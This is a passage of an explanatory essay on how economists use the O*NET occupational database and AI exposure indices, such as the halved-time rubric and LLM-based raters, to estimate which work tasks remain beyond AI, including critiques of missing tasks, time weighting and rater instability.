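# Measuring which work tasks remain beyond current AI

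## How O*NET describes work

O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, is a public database in which the US Department of Labor describes the tasks, skills and working conditions of about 920 occupations. Job seekers and career advisers use it to find out what an occupation involves. Economists use it to estimate which work artificial intelligence can affect. They rate each of an occupation's tasks by what AI could do with it, then combine the ratings into a score for the occupation. The OECD, the International Labour Organization and the International Monetary Fund rely on such estimates, as Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi note in *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026). Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026), in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System*, reviewed 19 core studies of AI's effect on work and found that 16 used the database in some way.

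### One occupation's record

O*NET's record for *Acute Care Nurses* is typical. It opens with a short description of the job and then lists 26 task statements, each describing one piece of the work, such as "Treat wounds or superficial lacerations" or "Obtain specimens or samples for laboratory work." Each statement has an importance score from 0 to 100. Life support and other emergency procedures score 97, documenting patients' care scores 96, and helping to develop practice protocols scores 64.

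O*NET's *Data Dictionary* (2026) gives the format of the three ratings used in a task list of this kind. Relevance is the percentage of respondents who say the task belongs to their job. Importance is their average rating on a five-point scale, which the website converts to the 0–100 score. Frequency sorts the answers into seven classes, from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more". In the dictionary's example, a task of shuttle drivers and chauffeurs has a relevance of 100% and an importance of 4.84. An estimated 83% of these drivers do the task daily, but the estimate is based on 61 answers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 50% to 96%.

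O*NET's frequency ratings show how often workers do a task but not how many hours they spend on it, so researchers have to estimate how much of the week it fills. Mouchel and colleagues use estimates that start from the relevance and frequency answers, while researchers at the AI company Anthropic asked their own model, Claude, to guess.

A task is "core" if at least 67% of respondents call it relevant and its average importance is at least 3.0. Every other task is "supplemental", but a supplemental task can still be important. One of the nurses' four supplemental tasks is adjusting patients' assistive devices, such as temporary pacemakers. Its importance score is 92, higher than all but six of the 22 core tasks. That score is well above the importance threshold, so the task must be supplemental because fewer than 67% of respondents called it relevant, though it matters a great deal to those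 who do it. An exposure index that gives supplemental tasks less weight will count adjusting these devices for less than attending patients' care meetings, a core task with an importance score of 71.

Each task statement belongs to a single occupation, which makes it hard to compare a nurse's list with a call-centre worker's. Work activities are broader categories that allow such comparisons. O*NET has 41 general, 332 intermediate and 2,087 detailed activities. For example, customer service representatives refer unresolved grievances to other departments. Their record includes a matching detailed activity, "Refer customers to appropriate personnel", which would also fit part of a receptionist's day. Respondents rate all 41 general activities for their occupation. For the nurses, scores range from 95, for documenting information and for caring for others, to 10, for repairing mechanical equipment.

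The record also includes scores for abilities, which are lasting capacities of the worker such as oral comprehension (78 for the nurses). Some of these scores seem inconsistent with the activity scores. Arm-hand steadiness and manual dexterity get 19 each, while the activity "handling and moving objects" gets 73. Part of the reason may be that trained analysts score the abilities (eight analysts in the dictionary's examples), whereas people from the occupation score the activities. An exposure index based on the ability scores will give steady hands little weight in nursing.

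The last category is work context, a set of survey answers about job conditions. Among the nurses, 88% said that a mistake they could not readily correct would usually be extremely serious, and 81% work close enough to other people to touch them. These answers describe the occupation as a whole, so discharge paperwork and running a ventilator share one rating for the consequences of error, even though paperwork mistakes are usually much easier to correct. Work context can therefore help identify occupations with a lot of high-stakes work, but not which of their tasks are high-stakes.

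Most task ratings come from people who hold the job. Where they are hard to find, because the occupation is small or new, O*NET uses occupation experts. *Supporting Statement Part B* (O*NET, 2018) defines an expert as someone who has worked in the occupation for at least a year, has five years' experience as a worker, trainer or supervisor, and has had some experience of it in the past six months. The groups can be small, and the percentages in the nurses' record fit a panel of 25 to 28 people. Response rates have also been falling, and O*NET (2024) responded by enlarging its samples and using experts more often. Since December 2025, AI and experts have together produced the scores for work styles, such as a tendency to innovate.

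Version 30.2 of the O*NET database, from February 2026, covers 923 occupations and 18,796 occupation-task pairs, or about 20 tasks per occupation. O*NET publishes updates every quarter, but each one renews only part of the database. Version 31.0 added new task ratings for 205 of the 911 occupations that have them. At 205 occupations a year, renewing all the ratings would take more than four years, or several generations of AI models. The task lists also leave out some work.

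### Why economists study tasks

The practice of studying work by task goes back to *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), in which David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued that computers substitute for people in routine tasks, which follow rules explicit enough to program, and complement people in nonroutine tasks that call for problem-solving or dealing with others. Most jobs contain both kinds. A bookkeeper adds up columns and also calms clients, so a machine that adds faster changes how the bookkeeper spends the day but doesn't determine whether the job survives. Research on AI has also shifted toward tasks. Some early work, such as Frey and Osborne's 2017 study, rated how susceptible whole occupations were to automation, but a single rating for acute care nurses has to average record-keeping with resuscitation. Studying individual tasks lets researchers make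 definite claims about a technology and check them.

Which tasks AI leaves to people also matters for pay. According to the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), work that a technology can take over tends to lose value, while work that it cannot do but someone still has to do tends to gain value. Two occupations with the same share of tasks within AI's reach could therefore fare quite differently if the remaining tasks require scarce skills in one and are easy chores in the other. A count of the tasks AI affects does not show which tasks remain.

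### Five claims about AI and a task

"AI can do this task" may mean any of five things, each with its own kind of evidence.

- Exposure: a rater, human or AI, judges that AI could substantially speed up or affect the task, whether or not anyone uses it. The usual threshold is halving the time at equal quality.
- Demonstrated performance: an AI system has attempted test versions of the task, and a known share of its output met a stated standard.
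- Workplace gain: people doing the task in a real job produce more or better output with AI than without it.
- Observed use: chat records or surveys indicate that people use AI for the task. The adoption rate is the share of workers who do the task and use AI for it.
- Replacement: AI now does work on the task that people used to do.

Two further terms describe how AI and a person divide the work. Automation means that AI completes the task and no person has to redo or edit the result. Augmentation means that AI helps a person who still does the task or corrects the result. Workplace gains and observed AI use can come from either.

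One task O*NET lists for customer service representatives, an occupation with 2.8 million US employees in 2024, is resolving service or billing complaints by exchanging merchandise, refunding money or adjusting bills. A rater who pictures someone reading an account and composing a reply will probably call this task exposed to AI, and can do so without testing any AI system on a complaint.

Suppose experienced supervisors accept 190 of a system's 200 answers to written complaints. A call centre might still gain nothing from this strong result. All the representatives in the survey are on the telephone every day, and 42% deal with unpleasant or angry people every day. Callers give facts out of order and leave some out. Refunds have to go through a billing system that the AI may not have permission to use. If a representative must check every proposed refund against the account, the checking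 can take as much time as the drafting saved.

Suppose next that one company overcomes these obstacles and its representatives settle more complaints an hour with no loss of quality. That company's gain is real, but adoption across the occupation can stay close to zero because other companies have not bought the system or forbid their staff to use it. Such gaps are common. The St. Louis Fed surveyed nearly 14,000 US workers between August 2025 and May 2026 and found that fewer than 3% of detailed work activities had an adoption rate above 50%. Medical secretaries and administrative assistants, who handle sensitive records, used AI at a rate of 16.8%, compared with the 61% predicted from exposure scores.

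Heavy use does not amount to replacement either. If every customer service representative in the country asked AI to draft replies but still decided every refund, adoption would be 100% and AI would only be augmenting their work. Replacement starts when AI issues the refund without anyone reworking it and the company stops assigning such complaints to people. Even then, the representatives may keep their jobs and spend the day on harder calls.

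The five claims also do not form a chain in which replacement implies use, use implies a gain, and so on down to exposure. In the same survey, 49% of laundry and dry-cleaning workers used AI, roughly double the rate that common exposure measures predicted, apparently because even manual jobs involve some planning and looking things up. People also use tools that do not make them faster. And a company can hand its complaints to a system that would fail the supervisors' test, if it saves enough on wages and its customers tolerate the result. Replacement is evidence that somebody found AI good enough or cheap enough, and telling which requires examining the output separately.

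A single number can also combine the claims. Mouchel and colleagues describe Anthropic's measure of how far Claude has come into use for each task, which is based on records of real use. The measure counts a task only if a 2023 exposure rating gave it at least half the maximum score. A task that the raters marked as unexposed therefore scores zero, however much people use Claude for it. Checking the exposure ratings against this measure partly means checking them against themselves.

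### What counts as a remaining task

A remaining task is one that no current AI system has been shown to complete to the required standard without human correction. Most exposed tasks could also be remaining tasks. For example, if AI halves the time a nurse spends on documentation, the task is exposed, but it is still a remaining task if the nurse has to correct the notes. Observed use is also weak evidence that AI can do a task alone, because so much of it is augmentation, where AI helps a person do the work. Stronger evidence would be a test on realistic cases with a suitable standard, or checked results from a workplace where AI does the task unaided.

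Whether a task remains beyond AI depends partly on "the required standard". The imaginary system above got 190 of 200 complaints right. That 95% may be enough for a shop that refunds ten dollars at a time. An insurer deciding whether a policy covers a burnt-down house would probably want higher accuracy, and for that insurer the task would remain beyond AI. The test also used only written complaints, while the O*NET sentence also covers angry callers and disputed deliveries. AI may handle only some of the cases that a task statement covers, and a yes-or-no entry for the whole statement doesn't show which ones.

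The phrase "has been shown" puts the burden of proof on the AI system. Tasks that nobody has tested count as remaining, along with tasks that AI has tried and failed, so the list of remaining tasks will always be longer than the list of tasks AI cannot do. A task's absence from the list does not mean that people have stopped doing it. They may continue for years because the AI costs more than they do, or because the law requires a person or customers want one.

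Four kinds of work come up again and again as candidates for what AI cannot do:

- Long work runs for days or months, so an early mistake has time to spread.
- Physical work needs a body on the spot, as when a nurse dresses a wound.
- Tacit work draws on knowledge that the people who have it cannot fully put into words.
- Accountable work needs a person who will answer for the result, and who can lose a licence or a lawsuit over it.

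## What a task list leaves out

Counting the tasks that remain beyond AI requires a reasonably complete list of tasks, but O*NET was designed for another purpose. As *Where can AI be used?* (2026) points out, occupational databases exist mainly to inform people looking for work or planning a career. A student considering becoming an actuary needs to know only the main duties, while an economist estimating how much of an actuary's work AI could take over also needs to know the minor duties, the hours each duty takes and the order in which they are done.

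### Missing tasks

The most direct way to check O*NET's task lists is to ask workers what they do. *TaskNet* (Wang, Haupt and colleagues, 2026) did this for six occupations. An interview system collected accounts of everyday work from 132 workers, and software standardised these and combined them into statements like O*NET's. One of the paper's six authors, Phil Lewis, works at the National Center for O*NET Development, which maintains the database.

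EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O*NET Database* (2026) reports that the workers listed 2,726 tasks, about 21 each, which the researchers condensed into 202 statements. O*NET analysts accepted all 202, but Nordqvist cautions in *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists* (2026) that this doesn't mean they are now in the public database. According to EconoTimes, a separate group of 318 workers then supplied 7,923 ratings of the statements' relevance and importance.

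O*NET lists 118 tasks for the same six occupations. Of TaskNet's 202 statements, 79 had no counterpart in O*NET and 58 refined an existing O*NET description. TaskNet matched only 75% of O*NET's entries, so about 30 official tasks did not come up in the interviews in recognisable form. Some may be obsolete, and others may be rare enough that an average of 22 interviews per occupation missed them.

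The researchers also compared both lists with reports from workers whose interviews were not used to build TaskNet. TaskNet covered 89% of the tasks these workers reported and O*NET covered 79%, which suggests that O*NET misses about a fifth of what workers say they do. The ten-point advantage is modest for a list that is 71% longer, so many of the 79 added tasks are probably ones that few workers mention. The workers in this check probably also spoke to the same interview system, which would favour a list built from such interviews. The gap nearly disappeared in a comparison with employers' job advertisements, where TaskNet matched 72.5% of the advertised activities and O*NET matched 70.2%.

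The new lists raised some estimates of AI exposure and lowered others, so no standard adjustment can correct for O*NET's omissions, and somebody has to find the missing tasks. AI itself recently created some of them. EconoTimes cites a research post in which Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to train and test AI, attributes five new or reshaped tasks to AI adoption. They include designing prompts and evaluating AI systems in software engineering, and reviewing AI-generated legal material. A task stays on the list of remaining tasks when AI's work on it needs this kind of human review, but a task list from before the technology would not include the reviewing.

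### Missing hours

Even a complete list would not show how much of the job each task fills. Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, estimate this from O*NET's frequency answers, which exist for about 12,500 tasks. They first work out what proportion of an occupation's workers falls into each frequency class, counting workers who call the task irrelevant as never doing it. They then convert each class into a number of occurrences a year. "Yearly or less" becomes 1, "daily" becomes 260 and "hourly or more" becomes 2,080, with four other values for the classes in between. Averaging over the workers gives the expected yearly count for the task, μ. The task's true share of working time would be

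share of task k = (μₖ × dₖ) / Σⱼ (μⱼ × dⱼ)

where d is the average time one occurrence takes and the sum runs over all the occupation's tasks. O*NET collects nothing on d, so Bouquet and Sheffi set it to 1 for every task. A task's share of the year's occurrences then stands in for its share of the hours.

Assuming that every task takes equally long can produce large errors. Suppose an analyst answers one email every working hour, or 2,080 a year, and writes 24 reports a year. Under that assumption, reports take up about 1% of the time spent on the two tasks. If an email takes five minutes and a report takes 16 hours, reports actually take up 69%.

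Bouquet and Sheffi acknowledge that their method may give too little weight to rare, lengthy work, and they test how much this matters. When they assume nonroutine tasks take twice as long as routine ones, the original shares still explain 86% of the variation in the new shares. When they assume five times as long, the figure falls to 56%. They also argue that durations are unlikely to differ by more than a factor of ten, while their frequency values range from 1 to 2,080. But the analyst's report takes 192 times as long as the email, and both are ordinary office work. Their test also lengthens all nonroutine tasks by the same factor, whether workers do them hourly or once a year, so it does not address whether rare tasks in particular are long.

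Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) try to supply the missing durations in *Estimating time spent on work tasks*. When they asked a language model for durations directly, its answers added up to more hours than people work. So they had it compare every pair of tasks in an occupation and choose the one that takes longer each time a worker does it. They then solved for durations that fit the resulting ranking and fill a seven-hour day when combined with O*NET's frequencies. To check the ranking, they had 10 or 11 workers in each of five occupations rank their own tasks. The method agreed with the workers' combined ranking about as well as a typical individual worker did.

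The researchers found that a task's frequency is a poor guide to the time spent on it. Rankings by frequency and by estimated hours were significantly correlated in only 131 of 876 occupations, and the average correlation in those 131 was negative. This is strong evidence against the equal-duration assumption, but the new estimates also have weaknesses. Workers confirmed the order of the task durations but not the hours, and for 64% of occupations the researchers had to drop part of the ranking before a solution existed.

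Weighting tasks by time changes how exposed many occupations look:

| Occupation | Share of tasks exposed | Estimated share of time exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Massage therapists | 44% | 16% |
| Forest and conservation workers | 29% | about 4% |
| Actuaries | 37% | 89% |

A list of exposed tasks leaves out how long each task takes. A massage therapist's exposed tasks include keeping treatment records, which takes little of the day, while an actuary's include analysing statistics and calculating premiums, which take most of it. For most occupations, a count of exposed tasks understates how many hours of work would be left for people, because tasks that call for judgment or dealing with people are less exposed and take longer than updating a record or answering an inquiry. When tasks are weighted by the time they take, eleven of the 25 most exposed occupations drop out of the top 25, and nine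 of these are clerical or customer service jobs.

Bouquet and Sheffi estimate that tasks AI raters judged unexposed take up 43% of US labour but only 34% of the wage bill, because much of this work is manual and poorly paid. Both methods divide the working day among the tasks O*NET lists, so they credit the hours spent on any unlisted task to other tasks.

### When one task sets the pace

Adding up tasks treats each one as separate from the rest, even when the hours for each are right. In their review for the O*NET Center, Putka and colleagues criticise most AI studies for this. They argue that performance of a job may be more than the "sum of its parts" because tasks depend on one another and often have to happen in a certain order. The table of O*NET's *task statements* has eight columns, including the wording, the date and the number of workers who responded, but none records which task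 comes before another or which needs another's result.

Suppose settling a home insurance claim takes ten tasks. Nine are paperwork at 20 minutes each, three hours in all, and the tenth is a four-hour visit to inspect the damage. An adjuster who does everything settles one claim in a seven-hour day. If AI takes over all the paperwork, the job is 90% automated by an unweighted task count, but the adjuster still needs four hours per claim and settles 1.75 a day, a gain of 75%. The gain may be smaller, because the adjuster also learned from the paperwork what to look for in the house. If reading up on the claim now adds half an hour to each visit, output falls to 1.56 claims a day.

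Another insurer splits the same work between a clerk, who does the paperwork, and an inspector, who visits the houses. The clerk can process 2.3 claims a day but the inspector can visit only 1.75 houses, so the office settles 1.75 claims. When AI takes over all the paperwork, the office still settles 1.75 claims a day. The office can either save the clerk's wages or train the clerk to inspect houses and settle 3.5. An index that adds up the tasks would be the same for both insurers.

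The distribution of exposure across a worker's tasks therefore matters as well as the average. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, found evidence of this inside firms. Higher average exposure reduced demand for an occupation's workers, but the loss was smaller when the exposure was concentrated in a few tasks, because workers could shift their effort to the others. The adjuster in the example can spend the freed hours on more visits, but the clerk has no unexposed task to move to without retraining.

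### Work outside the task statements

Putka and colleagues' other main criticism concerns what psychologists call contextual performance, behaviour that keeps an organisation running but isn't part of anyone's core technical duties. It includes cooperating, helping colleagues and doing more than the formal role requires, such as volunteering to help a new colleague learn the job. O*NET doesn't list such behaviour by occupation. Putka and colleagues expect AI to affect it far less than it affects tasks, and conclude that existing research may have overstated how far AI can automate or assist whole jobs.

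This expectation is reasonable, but they offer no measurements to support it. They would have language models write the missing lists, which would be used in six of the sixteen AI indices they propose for O*NET. Automation would also eliminate some contextual work, since much of it exists because people work in groups. If AI took over most of a department's tasks, there would be fewer new colleagues to help and fewer quarrels to settle. The remaining staff would still have other contextual work, such as noticing that neither of two departments is handling a customer's problem and taking it on.

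### The worker behind the statement

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, scrolled through O*NET's tasks in random order and became more confident that fairly narrow, "boring-looking" AI systems could automate more than half of them. Few of the tasks seemed to him to require long-term goals or broad ability. His sample of ten included cancelling postage stamps by hand, calculating how a debtor could pay off debts, and welding metal parts, and a specialised system for each of these is easy to imagine.

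One reader objected that O*NET's descriptions already assume a worker with fairly general abilities. Another task in the sample, teaching patients to use home health care equipment, illustrates this. Software can deliver the lesson, but a nurse would also notice if the patient was nodding without following, if her hands shook too much for the clasp, or if the only free socket was behind the bed. O*NET doesn't need to list these things, because a competent person notices them without instruction. Mouchel and colleagues similarly argue that tasks that look suitable for AI on paper may depend on physical access, live interaction, exact execution or responsibility for serious consequences.

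The objection is persuasive for tasks as people do them now. The same reader granted that companies could probably reorganise work so that narrow systems delivered much of the value, but a list of present-day tasks can't show how. Printed postage, for instance, removes the need to cancel stamps. Large language models also weaken the objection, since they are much more general than the systems Garfinkel had in mind. Whether they are general enough for a given task depends on its awkward cases, which task statements seldom describe. Workers know some things about these cases that nobody has written down.

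A task statement can also be too broad for a single answer about whether AI can do the task. The sample entry in O*NET's *Task Statements*, a core task of survey researchers, is to conduct surveys and collect data by seven methods, including focus groups and literature reviews. An AI system might be able to do the literature review but not run the focus group.

### Task lists and job advertisements

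That entry uses answers from 26 workers to represent everyone in the occupation, but people with the same job title often do different work. Because a task needs a relevance of only 67% to count as core, up to a third of workers may say that a core task is not part of their job. The low adoption rates in the St. Louis Fed's survey also mean that people doing very similar work often differ in whether they use AI.

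Job advertisements can show some of this variation, since each describes a particular position, and they are more current than O*NET. *Extracting O*NET Features from the NLx Corpus to Build Public Use Aggregate* (Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander, 2025) criticises O*NET for infrequent updates and small samples. It describes software that finds O*NET tasks, skills and wages in job advertisements. The researchers applied it to more than 155 million advertisements to produce monthly figures for 2015 to 2025. If employers stopped asking for a task, such figures could show the change years before O*NET next surveys the occupation.

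Putka and colleagues argue that O*NET is a better source than job advertisements on what a job involves. Its task information comes largely from people who do the work, and it goes through established quality checks. Advertisements are written partly to attract applicants, follow no common standard for content, and may come from employers who have never analysed the job systematically. Lewis also co-wrote this review, so the argument comes partly from inside the O*NET Center. It is still a strong argument when measuring what AI can do, because employers have little reason to advertise the dull or obvious parts of a job, many of which AI may be able to do. Putka and colleagues concede that advertisements are more current and show differences within an occupation, and they would use them after screening for quality.

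TaskNet's comparison with advertisements does not settle the dispute. Nearly 30% of the advertised activities had no match in O*NET, but almost as many had no match in the workers' accounts. Those activities could be real work that both sources miss, or duties that employers advertise and nobody performs. Meisenbacher and colleagues' software cannot resolve this because it searches for tasks that O*NET already lists, so it cannot find unlisted ones. Finding those takes open-ended interviews like TaskNet's, or observation of people at work.

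## What an exposure score measures

An exposure score depends on both the task list and the researchers' definition of AI, which has changed several times since 2017.

### The early indices

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2017) covered computerisation in general, including robots and ordinary software. Experts judged whether computers could take over the O*NET occupations they felt sure about, and a statistical classifier extended their answers to the rest. *What Can Machines Learn, and What Does It Mean for Occupations and the Economy?* (2018), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock, covered only machine learning, meaning software that learns from examples. They used a rubric to score how suitable each O*NET work activity was for machine learning.

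In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market* (2019), Michael Webb scored tasks without raters by comparing the text of patents with task descriptions. A task scored highly if its description resembled that of a patented invention. Webb scored tasks separately for robots, software and AI. Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans (2018) instead linked AI applications, such as image recognition, to the human abilities listed in O*NET, and scored each occupation by the abilities it needs.

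These indices often conflict. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of a decade of such scores that found weak and sometimes negative correlations between them. According to *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), the older measures of computerisation pointed to lower-paid, repetitive jobs, while newer measures of AI point to analytical, administrative and managerial ones. An analyst who used the older measures to look for work that machines could not do would have picked many of the jobs that now rank as most exposed.

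### The halved-time test

Most later research uses the index from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a study led from OpenAI. The index covers only large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and software built on them.

A rater imagines a worker of average skill who has a laptop, the usual software and OpenAI's most powerful model. The model can take in about 2,000 words and knows nothing from the past year unless the worker supplies it. The rater then judges whether it would cut the time for the task by at least half at equivalent quality, which means that whoever receives the result would not notice or care that AI had helped. Each task goes into one of four classes:

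- E0, no exposure: the model saves less than half the time, or the quality drops. Tasks that need a lot of contact in person also belong here.
- E1, direct exposure: a chatbot alone halves the time, as it might for translating a text or summarising a medium-length document.
- E2, integration-dependent exposure: a chatbot alone does not halve the time, but it is easy to imagine software built on it that would, such as a tool that searches a company's own records.
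- E3, exposure through images: the time halves if the system can also read and create pictures. Eloundou and colleagues merge this class with E2 in all their analyses.

"GPTs are GPTs" calls its 50% threshold "somewhat arbitrary". The researchers chose it because it was easy for raters to apply, and set it high because they guessed that actual time savings would fall short of the estimates.

An occupation then gets three scores. If E1 and E2 stand for the shares of its tasks in those classes, with E3 included in E2, the scores are

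α = E1

β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

ζ = E1 + E2

Suppose a job consists of 30% E1 work, 40% E2 work and 30% E0 work, measured by time. Then α is 0.3, β is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5, and ζ is 0.7. (Eloundou and colleagues had no time shares, so they mostly gave each core task twice the weight of a supplemental one.)

Most later studies use β, which is easy to misread because very different jobs can have the same score. A job made up entirely of E2 tasks has a β of 0.5, and so does a job split evenly between E1 and E0 tasks, so a β of 0.5 does not mean that half the job is exposed. All the tasks in the first job speed up enough, but only once somebody writes the software. In the second job, half the work speeds up immediately and new software adds nothing.

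The share of workers counted as highly exposed depends heavily on which score is used. By the human ratings, 3% of US workers had more than half their tasks exposed to a chatbot alone, and counting E2 tasks in full raised that figure to 49%. Most of the exposure in the 2023 index was therefore based on raters' judgments about software they could imagine, much of which did not exist yet.

### AI models as raters

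Eloundou and colleagues collected separate ratings from people and from GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The people were the authors and contractors who had experience reviewing OpenAI's models but no experience of most of the occupations. They mainly rated O*NET's detailed work activities, usually without knowing which occupation they were rating. This caused some odd results for activities such as "Execute sales or other financial transactions", which applies both to a casino cashier, who hands over money in person, and to an online merchant, who needs only a computer. GPT-4 rated every task together with its occupation.

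People and GPT-4 agreed for 80.8% of tasks on whether a chatbot alone would halve the time (labeled E1). Each gave that label to only about 15% of tasks, and two raters who assigned it at random at that rate would agree about 75% of the time. The correlation between people's and GPT-4's answers was just 0.22, compared with 0.65 on whether a chatbot with or without extra software would halve the time.

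Later researchers have often relied on GPT-4's ratings alone. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (November 2026), a study of working conditions, still uses them as its main measure of exposure to language models.

Another AI model might have given quite different ratings. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave the 2023 rubric and the same tasks to ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* reports that, across these models and GPT-4, the exposed share of the average job's tasks ranged from 14% to 51%, and the share of occupations at high risk ranged from 3% to 51%. Claude rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini rated them much lower. AI's estimated effect on employment in county data also depended on the rater. It was negative and significant with one model's scores, but positive and not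 significant with another's.

Yin and colleagues object that the method is circular, because the technology under study also does the measuring. They add that running the old rubric on a new model would not properly update the 2023 scores, because the new model's biases would be mixed up with real progress.

However, three newer models gave similar ratings in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026). They rated 17,951 O*NET tasks by how far AI could learn them through reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. The rubric includes a check that screens out physical tasks. The models' average scores were 29.2, 29.8 and 33.6, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's task ratings correlated at 0.90 with GPT-5.6 Luna's and at 0.87 with GLM-5.3's.

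AI raters can agree with each other, so part of the disagreement that Yin and colleagues found probably comes from the rubric. It refers to "the most powerful OpenAI large language model," which a model from 2025 may interpret as GPT-4 or something much stronger. But some of the disagreement seems to come from the work being rated. Lund and colleagues note that the models disagreed most about supervisors and jobs that mix mental and physical tasks, and agreed more about purely physical or purely verbal work.

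Agreement is also weak evidence of accuracy, because AI models learn from much the same text and can make the same mistakes about, for example, a phlebotomist's work. None of these studies had an AI system attempt the tasks.

### Seven models and a new rubric

Mouchel and colleagues rebuilt the index in a way that shows how much each design choice matters. Seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, each rated every occupation-task pair in O*NET. The models came from six developers, and each was small enough to run on a single graphics processor.

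The researchers kept the halved-time test but updated the imagined AI to a 2026 agent that can browse the web, fill in forms and work in office software with the worker's own login. It has no custom connection to company databases and cannot sense or move anything physical.

They then varied two choices, one of which was whether to give the model context. In the versions with context, a model received up to five passages from news articles and research abstracts, along with six O*NET work-context ratings for the occupation, such as how often its workers talk face to face. It also had to split the task into two to five subtasks and base its rating on the ones that take most of the time. In the other versions, it received only the rubric, the task, the occupation and the related work activities.

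The researchers also had to choose how to combine the seven models' ratings. They either averaged them equally or calibrated them by choosing the weights that best fit Anthropic's data on which tasks people use Claude for. Only 7.6% of the tasks had any recorded use, so low ratings fit best and calibration mostly favored the model that gave the lowest ratings. That model, Alibaba's Qwen3, had an average rating of 0.205, against 0.288 to 0.369 for the other six. It got 51% of the weight, while two models got none.

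| Version | Average task score | US workers in occupations above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 benchmark (GPT-4's ratings) | 0.348 | 36.2 million |
| No context, equal weights | 0.465 | 69.0 million |
| No context, calibrated | 0.377 | 49.9 million |
| Context, equal weights | 0.311 | 39.0 million |
| Context, calibrated | 0.257 | 30.1 million |

Estimates of the number of workers in highly exposed occupations range from 30 to 69 million, even with the same seven models applying the same definition of exposure to the same tasks. Adding context alone lowers the count by 30 million when the ratings have equal weights. Mouchel and colleagues cannot tell which part of the context causes the drop, because they added the passages, the work-context ratings and the subtask instructions together.

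### How much unbuilt software should count

The largest difference from the 2023 benchmark is in the integration-dependent tasks (E2 and E3). GPT-4 put 41.4% of tasks in these two categories, while the seven models with context put 12% to 24% there. But six of the seven put more tasks in E1 than GPT-4 did.

The 0.5 in the formula for β is thus an important number, and nobody measured it. Mouchel and colleagues replace it with a weight δ:

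score = E1 + δ × E2

Setting δ to 0 gives α, and setting it to 1 gives ζ. They then count the US workers in occupations that score above 0.5, in millions:

| Weight δ | 2023 benchmark | Context, equal weights | Context, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

Under the 2023 benchmark, the count of exposed workers grows more than thirteenfold as δ, the weight given to E2 tasks, goes from 0 to 1. The calibrated index counts more exposed workers than the benchmark when δ is 0 and far fewer when δ is 1. The two indexes rank occupations similarly at the usual δ of 0.5, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but the correlation is only 0.54 when δ is 0.

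With the usual half credit for E2 work and the usual threshold of 0.5, an occupation counts as highly exposed exactly when its share of E1 work is larger than its share of E0 work, because the three shares add up to 1. A job with 6% E1 work, 90% E2 work and 4% E0 work therefore counts as highly exposed, even though a chatbot alone would halve the time for only 6% of the work. If the E1 and E0 shares were swapped, the job would no longer count as highly exposed.

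Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle the right weight for E2 tasks, because it depends on what the index is for. That seems right for an index meant to warn of coming changes, but the answer is fairly clear for one meant to identify remaining tasks. An E2 task should get no credit until somebody has built and tested the software it needs, because software that doesn't exist hasn't completed any task. Even with a weight of zero, the index would overstate what AI can complete, since it gives full credit to every E1 task that a person still has to finish.

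### Who moves up and who moves down

At the usual weight, the calibrated index puts 64.9% of occupations at least 0.05 lower than the 2023 benchmark does, and 7.2% at least 0.05 higher. Some of the changes are very large:

| Occupation | 2023 benchmark | Context, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Court reporters | 0.96 | 0.21 |
| General pediatricians | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Paralegals | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Market research analysts | 0.50 | 0.89 |

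The occupations that rise mostly involve working with documents and analysis. In 2023, a chatbot needed extra software to read a long file or look up a recent fact, which put many of a paralegal's tasks in E2. The agent in the new rubric can do both, so those tasks move to E1. The occupations that fall are mostly physical or depend on dealing with people in real time.

The falls are harder to interpret. AI did not get worse at transcribing speech between 2023 and 2026, so the drop for court reporters must come from how the index works. Mouchel and colleagues changed the rubric, the models and the instructions together, so a comparison with the benchmark cannot separate their effects. One likely cause is that the new rubric puts a task in E0 when most of it requires being there in person.

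The new index also lowers exposure proportionally more for low-paid workers than for high-paid ones. For the lowest-paid fifth of workers, average exposure falls from 0.177 under the benchmark to 0.127 with context and 0.086 with both context and calibration. For the highest-paid fifth, it falls from 0.498 to 0.493 and then 0.418. The absolute gap between the two groups hardly changes, at 0.32 under the benchmark and 0.33 under the calibrated index, but the ratio between them rises from 2.8 to 4.9. A retraining programme aimed at occupations above 0.5 would cover 4.7% of the lowest-paid fifth under the benchmark and 0.5% under the calibrated index, while its coverage of the highest-paid fifth would rise from 34.2% to 38.4%.

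Some of this shift probably reflects who uses Claude. Recorded use is concentrated in computing, mathematics and other well-paid desk work, so calibration favours models that give low ratings to all other work. Mouchel and colleagues recommend the uncalibrated version for describing what AI can do.

The researchers admit several other weaknesses. No one with experience of the occupations has checked the ratings. During development, people and AI judges compared some of the new labels with older ones, but the researchers had picked cases likely to favour their own labels, so they don't count the results as evidence. The seven small models were judging what much larger systems can do, which may have made their ratings cautious, and each gave only one answer per task and version. The news articles came from English-language outlets and were biased toward business and technology. They covered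 physical work much less than office work, so the index is least reliable for many of the occupations whose scores it lowers most.

### Desk work and physical work

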